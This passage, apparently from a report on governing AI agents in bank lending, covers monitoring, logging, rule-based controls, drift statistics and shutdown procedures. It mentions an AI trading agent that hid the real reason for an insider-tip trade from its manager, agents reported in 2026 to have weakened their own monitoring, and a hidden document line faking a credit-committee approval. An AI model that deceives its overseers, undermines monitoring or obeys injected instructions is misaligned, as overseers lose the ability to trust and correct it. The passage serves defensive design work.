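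Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models from five families judge true and false claims. They mostly used simple classifiers to read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one kind of classifier, the average correlation between two models was 0.36 if they came from the same family and 0.26 if they came from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another kind of classifier, it was slightly higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so which two models were paired mattered far more than whether they came from the same family.

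In the loan example, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce undetected errors from 4.1% to 3.3% of files. Halving the reviewer's error rate from 20% to 10%, with the correlation still at 0.36, would reduce them to 2.9%. A bank should therefore look for a reviewer that is both independent and accurate, and should not accept a less accurate one merely because it comes from another developer.

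The experiment used fixed claims, no step-by-step reasoning and some quite small models, so its error rates won't match those of a current agent reading a loan file. But it does supply a useful check, in which testers put a claim and its opposite to each model separately. If both models accept both statements, they share at least one error, and testers can detect this without knowing which statement is true. The bank could ask both agents, in separate sessions, whether the $90,000 is revenue and whether it is not. For models' written answers, the check caught 30% to 78% of shared errors, depending on the dataset, after an adjustment for the models' tendency to answer yes. It can't catch two agents that are consistently wrong in the same way.

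### What AI reviewers catch

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports an experiment closer to document review. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Single reviews caught only 20% to 40% of the errors on average, depending on the reviewer and its instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from a different developer, caught the fewest, at 20%. Opus caught 27% when it reviewed its own work in a fresh session. The table shows what two reviews caught together.

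| Two reviews | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|
| Both by the model that wrote the work | 42.7% |
| One by that model, one by GPT-5.4 | 56.7% |
| Both by GPT-5.4 (29 of the 30 pieces) | 52.4% |

Adding GPT-5.4 clearly helped, but the gap between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. Song could not tell whether GPT-5.4 helped because it was different or because it was a better reviewer. Even the best pair missed 43% of the errors.

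The first row may also be too low because software matched the reviewers' findings to Korean descriptions of the errors, and many of the writing model's reviews were in English. Newer models will probably catch more, and results from tutorials may not carry over to loan memos. Still, a bank has little reason to assume an 80% catch rate without measuring it. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), which tested two models on scientific manuscripts, concludes that they may be useful for writing comments under human oversight but not for scoring, screening or checking figures.

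### AI agents in model validation

*Agentic AI Systems Applied to Tasks in Financial Services* (Okpala, Golgoon and Kannan, 2025) describes two crews of agents built at Discover Financial Services, one to develop models and one to validate them. The modelling crew prepared data, chose a model, trained it and wrote the documentation. The validation crew checked the documentation against a modelling guide, rebuilt the model, assessed its design and tested it on altered data. A human expert assigned each task and could correct the agents.

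The crews worked on three public datasets, covering card fraud, card approval and credit risk. The validation crew produced some useful results. For example, it found a weakness in the credit-risk model, whose accuracy fell from 93.4% to 79.1% when the crew shifted its inputs.

The two crews were not very independent of each other, however. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the modelling crew's documentation and powered the agent that checked it. GPT-3.5 Turbo trained the models and then rebuilt them with the same settings, which can expose a mistake in the reported results but not a poor choice of settings. The agent that judged the validation crew's work was a copy of the one that judged the modelling crew's, with added expertise in model risk. Okpala and colleagues checked every output by hand but did not report how many known errors the validation crew caught.

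Their paper contains a small error of its own. It defines class 1 in the credit-risk data as loans that defaulted, then puts 78% of the loans in class 1. If that were right, a model that found only 72.4% of defaults would be wrong on at least 21% of all loans, and its accuracy could not be 93.4%. The labels are almost certainly reversed. The mistake may have arisen in writing the paper rather than in the agents' work, but it shows that careful people working with AI checkers can still miss things.

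A further problem is deciding which detected faults to credit to the agents. A bank that introduces agents usually tidies its records and automates its routine tests at the same time, and those changes alone would find faults. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) proposes a protocol to separate the two effects. The bank first runs validation with automatic tests and no language model. It then adds one agent task and credits the agent with detecting a fault only if the automatic tests missed it. When an agent's finding suggests a new automatic test, the bank adds that test to the ordinary process for the next round.

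Ahmadi Achachlouei tried the scoring rules on six versions of an invented credit-scoring model, with five planted faults, using four simple scripts in place of agents. One script repeated what the automatic tests had found, another escalated everything, a third reported harmless differences as faults, and a fourth accepted whatever the developer wrote. All four found the three faults that the automatic tests had already reported and missed the other two, so counting the faults found did not distinguish the scripts. The protocol also recorded 12 unnecessary actions by the script that escalated everything and three false statements accepted by the one that relied on the developer.

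The paper reports no agent result. Nobody has yet run a language-model agent through the protocol, so whether one would add anything to a bank's automatic tests remains an open question. The protocol also has a test of cost. With $100,000 to set up the agent, $100 in other costs per validation and staff at $150 an hour, a bank that does 20 validations would have to save

$$\frac{100{,}000/20+100}{150}=34$$

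staff hours on each one to break even, after counting the time people spend checking the agent's work.

In the loan workflow, an AI reviewer is useful only if it catches problems that ordinary software can't, such as a deposit that looks like the owner's own money. Ordinary software can already check for a wrong account number.

### What human reviewers can and cannot add

Having a person review the memos avoids relying on vendor C's model for the check, but people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests even when other evidence contradicts it. This bias could easily develop in a loan officer who reads 20 memos a day if 1% of them are faulty. The officer would see a bad memo about once a week, and approving everything would be right 99% of the time.

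Officers who stop writing memos may also lose the skill to judge them. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues warn of this loss but do not measure it. They propose that a bank record how well its reviewers perform before it automates the work, give them regular exercises on realistic cases, and require a minimum amount of practice and periodic recertification.

The first measurement is urgent because the bank can't take it after officers have spent a year reading the agents' memos. The tests have to be fairly large. If an officer catches 80% of planted errors before automation and 60% a year later, 50 errors in each test are just enough to distinguish the fall from chance, and 25 are too few. Reviewing 50 files at 20 minutes each takes about 17 hours. The bank needs these tests to know whether its last human check works, though some managers will object to the time they take.

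Officers could get some of the practice from real work by deciding 20 of the 400 monthly loans without seeing the agents' memo. Validators could then compare these independent decisions with the agents'. On other files, an officer could note a provisional view before opening the memo. This takes longer, so managers should allow for it when they set targets.

### Judging whether a challenge was real

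A bank can hold all the right meetings without effective challenge, so an auditor or examiner could look for four kinds of evidence of it.

| Question | Evidence to ask for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Did findings change the system? | Dated findings, each with the resulting change to a prompt, link, limit or approval | Trivial findings can fill the record |
| Can the challenger refuse approval? | A refusal or restriction that managers upheld, and a manual process ready to take over | A power that nobody has used may not survive a deadline |
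| Does the reviewer run on a different foundation model? | Written disclosure of both models and their versions | A weaker model may catch less, and a different one may share the same errors |
| What share of planted errors did the reviewer catch? | Catch rates by type of error, along with false alarms | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |

The catch rate is probably the most informative measure because it directly measures the result of the challenge. With 50 planted errors, a reviewer that misses 20% should catch about 40, and one that misses 60% should catch about 20, so the bank can easily tell them apart. Checking a sample of the runs an AI reviewer passed is much less efficient. If 5% of 3,000 runs contain errors, a random sample of 150 passed runs would contain one or two missed errors with the better reviewer and four or five with the worse one, and chance could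 hide that difference.

To make planted errors realistic, validators can base them on mistakes that people have found in the credit memo agent's work. Neither vendor B nor the small-business unit should know which new files contain the planted errors. Some of the files without planted errors should contain something odd but correct, such as an unusual but legitimate deposit.

The bakery's bank fails the question about foundation models, since its credit memo and review agents both run on vendor C's. Before it pays for a new review agent and another 3,000 validation runs, it should give the same 50 planted errors to the current review agent, to one built on another model and to a few loan officers. If the current agent misses 30 errors and the alternative misses 10, the bank has a strong case for switching. If both miss the same 25, switching models will not help, and the bank would do better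 to spend the money on loan officers' time.

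## Monitoring agents in use, and stopping them

Once the challengers approve the loan workflow and the bank's five agents start lending, staff have to notice when something goes wrong and stop it before it becomes expensive. The bank already has a routine for monitoring its scoring model, but it is based on the assumption that errors cause damage slowly.

### Why periodic reviews are too slow

Staff usually monitor a scoring model in batches. Every month or quarter they calculate a population stability index (PSI), which measures how far the mix of applicants' scores has moved from the mix the developers expected. If $e_i$ is the expected share of applicants in score band $i$ and $a_i$ is the actual share, then

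$$\text{PSI}=\sum_i (a_i-e_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}.$$

If the low-score band grows from 20% to 30% of applicants and the high-score band shrinks from 80% to 70%, the index is about 0.05. Under a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 is stable and one above 0.25 is a large change. About once a year, staff also back-test the model and decide whether to keep, refit or replace it.

A scoring model that drifts for three months makes the bank's new loans a little riskier, which the bank can usually tolerate. The payment agent can send $80,000 to a thief in seconds, and if it does so once in a month of 400 loans, its success rate for that month is still 99.75%.

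*Scalable Runtime Governance for Agentic AI in Financial Services* (Szpruch, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2026) argues that average results can look acceptable while individual runs fail badly, because a small change in wording can send an agent down a different path. It recommends runtime governance, in which banks enforce policy while each run is in progress. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework for examiners covers average performance but also real-time observation and rare events that could cause material harm. A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* reports that the Monetary Authority of Singapore has published an industry white paper on runtime controls.

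### Following one loan through every agent

To monitor a run, the bank needs a record of it. Szpruch and colleagues use a format from ordinary software engineering, in which one run is a trace and each step or tool call within it is a span. A span records which agent acted, whether it read, wrote or sent something, which permission it used, and any approval or refusal.

Each of the four vendors probably keeps logs under its own reference numbers. If two businesses borrow $80,000 on the same day, staff may be unable to tell which memo led to which payment. The bank should issue one identifier when the bakery's application arrives and require every agent to attach it to each message and tool call. The bank cannot see inside the bakery's own agent, but it can log every message the agent sends or receives.

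*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on AI agents that trade securities and lists ten things worth recording. The table applies that list to the loan, starting with what researchers record most often.

| What to record | Example from the bakery's loan | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reasoning and confidence | The review agent's reason for approving | Vendor B |
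| Inputs, with times | The tax return, and when it arrived | The bank |
| Model version and configuration | The version of vendor C's model, and the prompt's hash | Vendors B and C |
| Messages between agents | The remark about the $90,000 deposit | The bank, if messages pass through its systems |
| Results over time | How often confident approvals ended in default | The bank |
| Memory | The credit memo agent's notes on past cases | The bank |
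| The authority behind each action | The approval that released the $80,000 | The bank |
| Human intervention | The name of an officer who released a held payment | The bank |
| Outside records | The receiving bank's confirmation of the account and amount | Another bank |
| Repeat runs | Whether the review agent approves the same file again | The bank and vendor B |

Ren and colleagues judge such records by whether a reviewer can reconstruct a single decision from them. They think this takes five elements: the inputs with their times, the reasoning, the model version, the authority for the action and any human intervention. None of the studies they reviewed recorded more than three. These were research projects, so a bank's own systems may do better.

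The stated reasoning is the easiest of these to collect and the least reliable. In one experiment in the survey, a trading agent acted on an insider tip in most runs and usually hid the real reason from its manager. Repeat runs are also limited as evidence, because leading models in another study made the same decision on identical inputs only 50% to 96% of the time. A different answer on a second run therefore doesn't prove that anything has changed.

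Links between records make them useful after an error. Suppose the bank finds that the document reader misread a tax form. If each memo's record points to the figures it used, and each payment's record points to its memo, staff can find every loan that relied on that form and leave the others alone. Finding the original fault is harder. In a test of failed runs by teams of agents, the best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the decisive step only 14.2%, according to Ren and colleagues. The bank should expect to need people to read logs after a serious error.

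Staff also need the logs to be kept long enough and to stay unaltered. The EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, which is too short for a loan that may default after three years. US securities brokers must either store electronic records in a form nobody can overwrite or keep an audit trail that can recreate anything altered or deleted. A bank could reasonably apply the brokers' standard to its agents' logs and keep them for the life of each loan. In 2026, developers reported cases of agents weakening their own monitoring, so the agents should have no permission to edit the logs or change the alarms.

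### Rules that ordinary software can enforce

Staff who rely on a log alone learn about actions only after they happen, so Szpruch and colleagues put ordinary software between the agents and the bank's systems. The software tracks the state of each run, such as whether anyone has approved the memo, and permits only the actions the bank has listed for that state. Each rule must produce a yes or no from recorded facts, within a fixed time and without consulting a language model.

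Their main example is also a credit memo. In the first version, the only safeguards are instructions in the agent's prompt and checks by a language model. The table compares this version's failures with what the rule-based software does.

| Failure with prompts alone | Response of the software |
|---|---|
| The agent uses accounts that are 26 months old, although the limit is 18 | It compares the dates and stops the run |
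| The agent counts earnings twice and reports a coverage ratio of 2.82 instead of 1.82 | It recalculates the ratio and finds the mismatch |
| A line hidden in a document claims that the credit committee has approved | It looks for an approval record and finds none |
| The agent accepts "approval confirmed verbally" | It requires a logged approval from an authenticated person |

Each run ends when the agent completes the task, escalates a result it cannot confirm, or abstains because it has used up its permitted steps without reaching a result. The bank should count escalations and abstentions separately. More escalations may mean that the data has worsened or the model has changed, while more abstentions may mean that the files have become harder or the step limit is too low.

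There is some evidence that this kind of design works. In a test described by Ren and colleagues, an agent with direct authority accepted all 36 attempts to make it take an unauthorised action, and an agent with rules in its prompt accepted 20. Separate software that decided what to authorise accepted none, and still allowed all eight legitimate actions. Eight is a very small sample, though, and the researchers who ran the test offered it only as a demonstration of the mechanism. Szpruch and colleagues report no trial of their own framework in a bank.

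The framework also has a gap, because one rule needs a score for how well the current task matches verified knowledge, but the paper rules out basing binding decisions on language-model judges or text-similarity scores. It is hard to see what else could score a written memo this way. In the bakery example, software can check the loan against the lending limit, but it can't determine whose money the $90,000 was. It could at least refuse to release any loan until the document reader's remark is answered.

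### Watching the pattern of decisions

Agents' behaviour can change without any run breaking a rule. The review agent might return fewer memos each month, or search the lending policy less often. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues at Santander's AI lab propose a statistic called $M_2$ for detecting such changes. It compares a group of agents' decisions with those the bank expects.

Suppose the bank sorts its 400 monthly applications by outcome.

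| Outcome | Expected share ($p$) | Observed share ($q$) |
|---|---|---|
| Approved at first review | 60% | 75% |
| Approved after a return | 15% | 5% |
| Referred to a loan officer | 15% | 10% |
| Withdrawn by the applicant | 10% | 10% |

For each outcome, let $m_i$ be the average of the two shares, so $m$ = 67.5% for the top row. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far each distribution is from this average:

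$$D_{JS}=\frac12\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\frac12\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}.$$

The largest value it can take is $\ln 2$, or about 0.693, when the two distributions have no outcome in common. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from one gives

$$M_2=1-\frac{D_{JS}}{\ln 2}.$$

An $M_2$ of 1 means the agents decide exactly as expected, and 0 means their decisions have no overlap with the expected ones. Here the first sum is 0.0175 and the second is 0.0220, so $D_{JS}$ is 0.0198 and $M_2$ is about 0.97.

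A score of 0.97 should worry the bank. If nothing had changed, chance alone would push $M_2$ for 400 applications below about 0.996 in only one month out of twenty. The bank therefore has to base the threshold on the number of decisions and outcomes, not on a general sense that 0.97 is high. It also cannot tell from $M_2$ alone what caused the change. The memos may have improved, or the review agent may have become careless.

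The PSI for the same table is 0.16, which also suggests a shift. $M_2$ stays between 0 and 1 even if one outcome disappears entirely, whereas the PSI becomes infinite. This is a modest advantage, and de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues list the PSI among several simpler methods that $M_2$ still has to outperform in real use.

They tested $M_2$ in a simulation against a monitor that only counted prohibited actions. The simulated agents chose among eight kinds of action, one of them prohibited, and each monitor saw 400 decisions per step. Both monitors had thresholds that gave false alarms at most 5% of the time. The median warning from $M_2$ came 65 steps before the agents crossed the limit on prohibited actions, compared with 12 steps for the other monitor.

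The set-up largely guaranteed this result. For the first 70 steps of each drift, the agents only changed how often they took the seven permitted actions, and the share of prohibited actions began to rise after that. A monitor that counts prohibited actions has nothing to detect during those first steps, while $M_2$ is sensitive to changes in how often agents take permitted actions. If the agents had gone straight to the prohibited action, $M_2$ would have lost most of its lead. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that they built the drift this way. They claim only that $M_2$ can warn earlier when the pattern of actions changes before the harm appears, and nobody knows how often real agents fail in that order.

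The bakery's bank would also need a long time to collect the data. At 400 applications a month, one step takes a month, so a 65-step warning would span more than five years. The method suits high-volume work better. At 600 payments an hour, a step takes 40 minutes and 65 steps take about 43 hours.

$M_2$ can also miss harm that leaves the shares unchanged. If the review agent approves its usual 60% of applications at first review but chooses the wrong ones, $M_2$ stays at 1. The loan made against the owner's own $90,000 counts as an ordinary approval.

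### How many wrong payments leave before anyone notices

People still have to check samples for errors that break no rule and change no pattern. Suppose the bank gives its payment agent a bigger job, paying business customers' suppliers. The agent makes 600 payments an hour, 1% of them are wrong, and reviewers check a random 5%. Of the 6 wrong payments each hour, reviewers see 0.3 on average. That is one every 3.3 hours, during which the agent makes about 20 wrong payments.

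The figure of 20 depends only on the sampling rate, because 1/0.05 = 20. If only 0.1% of payments were wrong, reviewers would wait 33 hours to see one, but about 20 wrong payments would still have gone out by then. One time in twenty, the number would be 58 or more. Checking 10% of payments would halve the average to 10, but reviewers would have to read 60 payments an hour instead of 30, which at two minutes each takes two people instead of one.

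This assumes that reviewers look at each payment immediately, recognise every error and stop the agent at once. If they read the sample a day later, another 144 wrong payments go out. Software can check every payment for some errors, such as an account number that doesn't match the invoice, so the bank can save its reviewers for errors that need judgement.

Waiting for losses before investigating is worse. Ren and colleagues describe attacks that changed trading agents' decisions but caused a median loss of zero. A bank that investigated only after losing money would have missed many of these attacks, including some that an attacker could later repeat with larger sums.

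### Which changes require fresh validation

Most of the bank's evidence about its agents comes from tests of one configuration, so the bank needs a list of changes that require it to review the approval again, and a way to detect each one.

| Change | Example | How the bank can notice | What to test again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model update | Vendor C releases a new version | Vendor notice, and reruns of old files | All agents on that model, then the whole workflow |
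| New tool or wider permission | The review agent gains the ability to email applicants | A nightly comparison of permissions with the inventory | That agent, and every action the tool makes possible |
| New link | The intake agent starts writing to the payment agent | A message between two agents that the inventory does not connect | Both agents together, including with faulty messages |
| New type of external agent | Applicants' agents begin to negotiate terms | A growing share of unfamiliar message formats | The intake agent, against imitations of the new type |
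| Drift or incident | $M_2$ falls, or a customer reports a wrong payment | Monitoring and complaints | The agents and links that the logs point to |

While the tests run, the bank can keep using the old configuration if it still works, or send new files to loan officers. Nagaraj and Lee say a new kind of attack should also prompt a review, even if nothing inside the bank has changed.

Rerunning every test after every small edit would be impractical. Szpruch and colleagues suggest five questions for deciding whether approval can carry over to a new use of agents that the bank has already tested. The bank asks whether the new use gives the agents more freedom to plan their own steps, whether it gives them stronger permissions, and whether a failure would do more harm, reach more people or outside systems, or be harder to reverse. If every answer is no, the existing evidence can stand. The same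 questions work for changes to an existing workflow, as long as staff compare each change with the last configuration they fully tested. If they compare it only with the previous edit, several changes that each look harmless could together produce an agent that nobody has validated.

An agent's behaviour can change without any edit that staff would notice. Ren and colleagues point out that an agent's documented use can become outdated because the agent may start calling other tools or acting more often.

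### A software update that cost $460 million

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US trading firm, placed millions of unintended trades within 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). That is roughly $10 million a minute. The cause was a badly controlled change to conventional software, with no AI agent involved.

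The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, set out its case against Knight Capital in an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight's router filled large "parent" orders by sending smaller "child" orders to the market. Feldman's brief on the case, also titled *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, recounts that a technician failed to copy new code to one of the router's servers and that no other technician checked. The old code on that server had once stopped sending child orders when the parent order was filled, but Knight had since moved that feature and never retested the code.

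Orders for a new New York Stock Exchange programme then triggered the defect, and the router could no longer detect when orders had been filled, according to CLMR's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*. The SEC charged that Knight ignored error messages before the orders flooded the market, as MLex's *SEC fines Knight Capital $12 mln for 2012 trading violations* (2013) reports. The SEC (2013) also faulted Knight for not adequately reviewing whether its controls worked. Knight paid $12 million to settle.

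The loan workflow could fail in a similar way if one server kept last month's review agent while the others ran the new one. Before the first file goes through, software should confirm that every server is running the same approved versions. The bank also needs a limit that works whatever the cause of the error. It normally lends about $1.6 million a day, in 20 loans averaging $80,000. A daily cap of $2 million, set in the payment system where no agent can change it, would stop a runaway payment agent within its first day.

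### Five responses, from an alert to manual work

A fault in an agent doesn't always justify shutting it down. The Santander paper recommends a series of steps, from closer monitoring through reduced authority and isolation to a controlled shutdown. For the loan workflow, the bank would add another step, returning to manual work.

| Response | Possible trigger | What happens | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|---|
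| Alert | $M_2$ falls below its threshold | Staff read a sample of recent runs while the agents continue | Software |
| Reduced authority | Staff find an approval that breaks lending policy | The limit for loans without an officer falls from $100,000 to $10,000 | Software or the workflow's owner |
| Isolation | A document contains hidden instructions | The agent that read it keeps running on copies, and its output reaches nobody | Any employee on duty |
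| Shutdown | A payment goes to the wrong account, or the daily cap is reached | The bank cancels the agent's login and keeps its logs | Software or any employee on duty |
| Manual fallback | The shutdown will last more than a few hours | Loan officers take over new and unfinished files | The workflow's owner |

The bank does not have to take the steps in order. A payment to a thief should lead straight to a shutdown. Restarting an agent should be harder than stopping it, and should require approval from someone outside the small-business unit.

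Thresholds for automatic action need to allow for false alarms. If the bank runs 50 monitors every day, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will get an average of 2.5 false alarms a day. Staff can handle that many alerts but not that many shutdowns, and they would probably switch the monitors off if the shutdowns continued. The bank could require stronger evidence for an automatic shutdown, such as two different monitors raising alarms together or a single breach of a hard limit. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues suggest measuring how often containment is unnecessary and how much it delays customers.

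A shutdown must also work without the agent's cooperation. A message asking the review agent to stop works only if the agent reads and obeys it, but cancelling its login takes effect whatever the agent does. If the agent runs on vendor B's servers, cancelling the login stops new access to the bank's systems, but vendor B still holds any files the agent has already received. The contract should therefore require vendor B to stop the agent too.

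According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework describes arrangements for detection, containment, suspension and recovery that a bank may document and test. It is worth running the test on a quiet day with the staff who would handle a real incident. The most useful result is the time between the alarm and the agent's last action.

### What happens to the agents left waiting

Stopping one agent in a workflow leaves the others with unfinished work. If the bank stops the review agent, the credit memo agent keeps sending it memos and may resend them as if they had failed. The bakery's agent, with no reply, may submit a second application. When the review agent restarts, it could approve two memos for the same oven. Each loan should therefore have one reference number that the payment system will accept only once, and the intake agent should tell applicants that their files are on hold.

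If staff stop the review agent because it has been approving bad loans, some of its approvals may already be on their way to the payment agent. Staff should trust these latest approvals least. They should stop payments before anything else, then hold every approval the review agent has issued since the fault began. If nobody knows when it began, they may have to hold every approval issued since the last sample that showed no errors.

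A waiting agent may also look for another way to finish its task. For example, the credit memo agent might try to pass a memo directly to the payment agent. The bank can prevent this by making the payment agent accept approvals only from the review agent or a named loan officer, and by explicitly instructing every other agent to wait when a stage is closed.

If the payment agent is stopped halfway through a task, it may have sent the $80,000 but not yet recorded the payment. On restarting, it would find an approved loan with no recorded payment and send the money again. Before any restart, staff should compare the loan files with the bank's account records, which the agent cannot alter.

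Manual work rarely keeps up while the agents are stopped. If a loan takes an officer three hours and the bank has kept three officers, they can process eight loans a day. If 20 applications arrive a day, the backlog grows by 12 a day and reaches 60 after a five-day week. When the agents return, they could clear the backlog in hours, and the resulting payments would hit the daily cap. Managers would be tempted to raise the cap just when the bank has least reason to trust the agents. It would be safer to release the backlog over a week or two, with officers checking the early files.

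### When detection comes too late

The responses described so far all begin after a person or system detects a fault, which is too late to prevent irreversible harm. Nagaraj and Lee advise preventing such harm by removing the agent's ability to cause it. Their advice rests on a proof that if irreversible harm is large and frequent enough, no amount of spending on review and recovery can bring it within the bank's limits.

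They measure harm by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1% of tasks. Let $p$ be the probability that a task includes an irreversible harmful action, and $\theta$ the least that such an action costs. Without prevention,

$$\text{expected shortfall}\ \ge\ \theta\times\min\left\{1,\frac{p}{0.01}\right\}.$$

In Nagaraj and Lee's example, $\theta$ is $50,000 and $p$ is about 0.59%. These actions make up about 59% of the worst 1% of tasks and each costs at least $50,000, so the average cost of that worst 1% is at least about $30,000, compared with the example's limit of $2,500. A designer can do this calculation before anyone builds the agent, and if the result exceeds the bank's limit, better monitoring will not bring it within the limit.

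The proof depends on assuming that review cannot intercept the irreversible act. That assumption already contains much of the conclusion, since a review that cannot stop an action cannot reduce the harm from it. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if review blocks the action with probability $q$, the minimum falls to $(1-q)$ times its former value. In their example, review would have to block about 92% of these actions to bring the $30,000 minimum within the limit. The loss in their simulation was higher, about $148,000, because most irreversible actions cost far more than $50,000. Review would have to block about 98% of them to bring that loss within the limit.

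Even if review blocks most harmful actions, too many may still get through when volume is high. In a customer-service simulation with illustrative inputs, review blocked 90% of the harmful actions it examined, but it could not examine every action. This left about a 0.066% chance of an irreversible event per task, or about 660 expected events a year at a million tasks a year.

Whether the assumption holds depends partly on how the bank designs the workflow. A reviewer can't stop a payment that leaves immediately. If the bank holds each loan payment for four hours, an employee has time to check it before the money leaves, which could prevent much of the harm. With only 20 loans a day, one person could check them all. At 600 payments an hour, a four-hour hold would leave 2,400 payments waiting, far more than a small team could read.

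Some actions are better removed altogether. The credit memo agent does not need other customers' accounts to assess a bakery, because the bank can give it industry averages. If the agent has no access to a competitor's revenue, it cannot disclose that figure, however cleverly an attacker words the request. Requiring an employee to confirm any changed account number similarly prevents an agent from acting on the change alone, although a bakery that really has changed its bank must wait for the employee to call back.

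## Adding up the risk across agents and across banks

The bakery's bank may run fifty workflows, and other banks buy agents from the same vendors. Many banks examine models one at a time, so they would miss a fault that all these agents share. This is one objection to model risk management, though the written guidance doesn't limit banks to examining models individually.

### Aggregate risk in the guidance

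In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to consider model risk "from individual models and in the aggregate". They said aggregate risk comes from interactions and dependencies among models, from shared assumptions, data or methods, and from anything else that could harm several models at once. In the loan workflow, the lost remark is an interaction and vendor C's foundation model is a shared method.

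The Federal Reserve and OCC kept this list almost word for word in SR 26-2. They no longer write that banks "should" consider aggregate risk, only that sound practice involves assessing it. They also dropped instructions to test how a model's results affect other models that use them and to have senior managers report to the board on aggregate model risk. *How SR 26-2 Changes the Model Risk Playbook*, from the industry association ProSight, finds a greater emphasis on aggregate risk in the new guidance. The emphasis may be greater because the rest of the text is shorter, but the idea is fifteen years old. SR 26-2 excludes agents, so the list doesn't formally apply to them.

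### How far banks put it into practice

Nine years after SR 11-7, the consulting firm Guidehouse reported that few institutions assessed risk across their whole model inventory (*Can Aggregated Model Risk Be Larger Than the Sum of Individual Models' Risks?*, 2020). It described two ways to do so. A bank can score every model on features such as complexity and impact and combine the scores, or it can use past losses caused by models to project future ones. The scores are subjective and don't translate into dollars. Records of past losses are sparse, and the projection is itself a model that can be wrong.

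Adding up separate scores can also hide risk that the agents share. Five medium-risk agents get the same total whether they run on five foundation models or on one, unless the score sheet covers shared dependence. Adding up separate dollar estimates can also mislead. In a small worked example in *Model Risk in Credit Portfolio Models* (2021), allowing for errors in several inputs at once raised the estimated extreme loss by 187 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), from 387 to 574, which was more than the sum of the separate effects. One toy portfolio can't show how common this is, but it does show that simple addition isn't a safe default.

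Many bank models failed together during the pandemic. The shutdown, government support and rapid recovery were all outside what most models assumed, according to *Covid chaos spurs on search for model risk aggregation*, an article on Risk.net. The article reports that banks find it easier to analyse clusters of models than all of a bank's models at once. The same approach would suit agents, with everything that runs on vendor C's model as one cluster.

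Later surveys suggest that banks have improved their records more than their analysis. Three-quarters of the 87 banks in Deloitte's *EMEA Model Risk Management Survey* (2025) had at least 75% of their models in a formal inventory, and almost two-thirds had defined how much model risk they would accept. Only 29% of those using AI thought their framework fully adequate for it. The Bank of England's *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the Prudential Regulation Authority discussed AI with 21 firms in October 2025. The Bank's slides for the meetings, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), warn that missing or inaccurate inventory entries give a firm an incomplete view of aggregate risk. They add that an AI technique may look unimportant in each portfolio but matter a great deal when a firm uses it in many.

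In a survey by ProSight (2026), 59% of respondents kept AI systems in a separate inventory, up from 14% a year earlier, and 42% never validated the systems in it. At such a bank, the scoring model would be in one list and the credit memo agent that runs it in another, so someone who read only one list would not see the link between them.

### A shock that hits every agent at once

Nagaraj and Lee try to calculate the cost of shared dependence. Suppose many agents across many banks run on vendor C's model. Each agent loses an average of $1,000 a month through its own mistakes, which are unrelated to the other agents' mistakes. Each month there is also a 0.5% chance that vendor C releases a faulty update, which would cost every agent another $100,000. The expected monthly loss per agent is $1,000 + 0.005 × $100,000 = $1,500.

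Now take the worst 1% of months. The faulty update occurs in 0.5% of months, so it accounts for half of them. In those months the average agent loses $101,000, and in the other half it loses about $1,000, which gives an average of $51,000. If $M$ is the loss from the shock, $p$ its probability, $\mu$ the background loss and $\tau$ the point where the tail begins (here 99%), the expected shortfall per agent approaches

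$$\frac{Mp}{1-\tau}+\mu=\frac{\$100{,}000\times0.005}{0.01}+\$1{,}000=\$51{,}000$$

as the number of agents grows. The formula requires $p$ to be no more than 1%. If the shock were more likely than that, it would fill the whole tail, and the figure would be $101,000.

Adding agents does not help. If each of 1,000 agents instead had its own independent 0.5% chance of losing $100,000, about five would lose that much in a typical month and about twelve in the worst 1% of months, when the average loss per agent would be only about $2,200. The expected loss per agent is $1,500 in both cases, so a bank that looks only at averages could not tell them apart.

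Nagaraj and Lee point out that the same mathematics describes loan portfolios. Lending to more firms reduces the effect of one firm's bad luck but not the effect of a recession. Their new claim is that a widely used foundation model can create the same kind of shared risk as a recession. Their simulations of up to 2,048 agents matched the formula to within about 0.3%, but this confirms only the arithmetic.

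### Agents that respond to one another

So far each agent has reacted only to the shock. Agents may also react to what other agents do. For example, a credit agent may become stricter with bakeries because other banks' agents have.

Nagaraj and Lee assume that each agent adds a share $\lambda$ of its peers' average loss to its own. If $X$ is the average loss the agents would have without this response, and $\bar L$ the average with it, then

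$$\bar L=X+\lambda\bar L,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \bar L=\frac{X}{1-\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda$ = 0.5, every figure doubles. The expected loss rises from $1,500 to $3,000, and the average loss in the worst 1% of months rises from $51,000 to $102,000.

A constant $\lambda$ amplifies a shock but can't create one. Without the faulty update, a large group of agents would lose an average of $2,000 every month instead of $1,000, but no month would stand out. Anyone who argues that interaction alone threatens the financial system therefore has to explain what shock the interaction amplifies.

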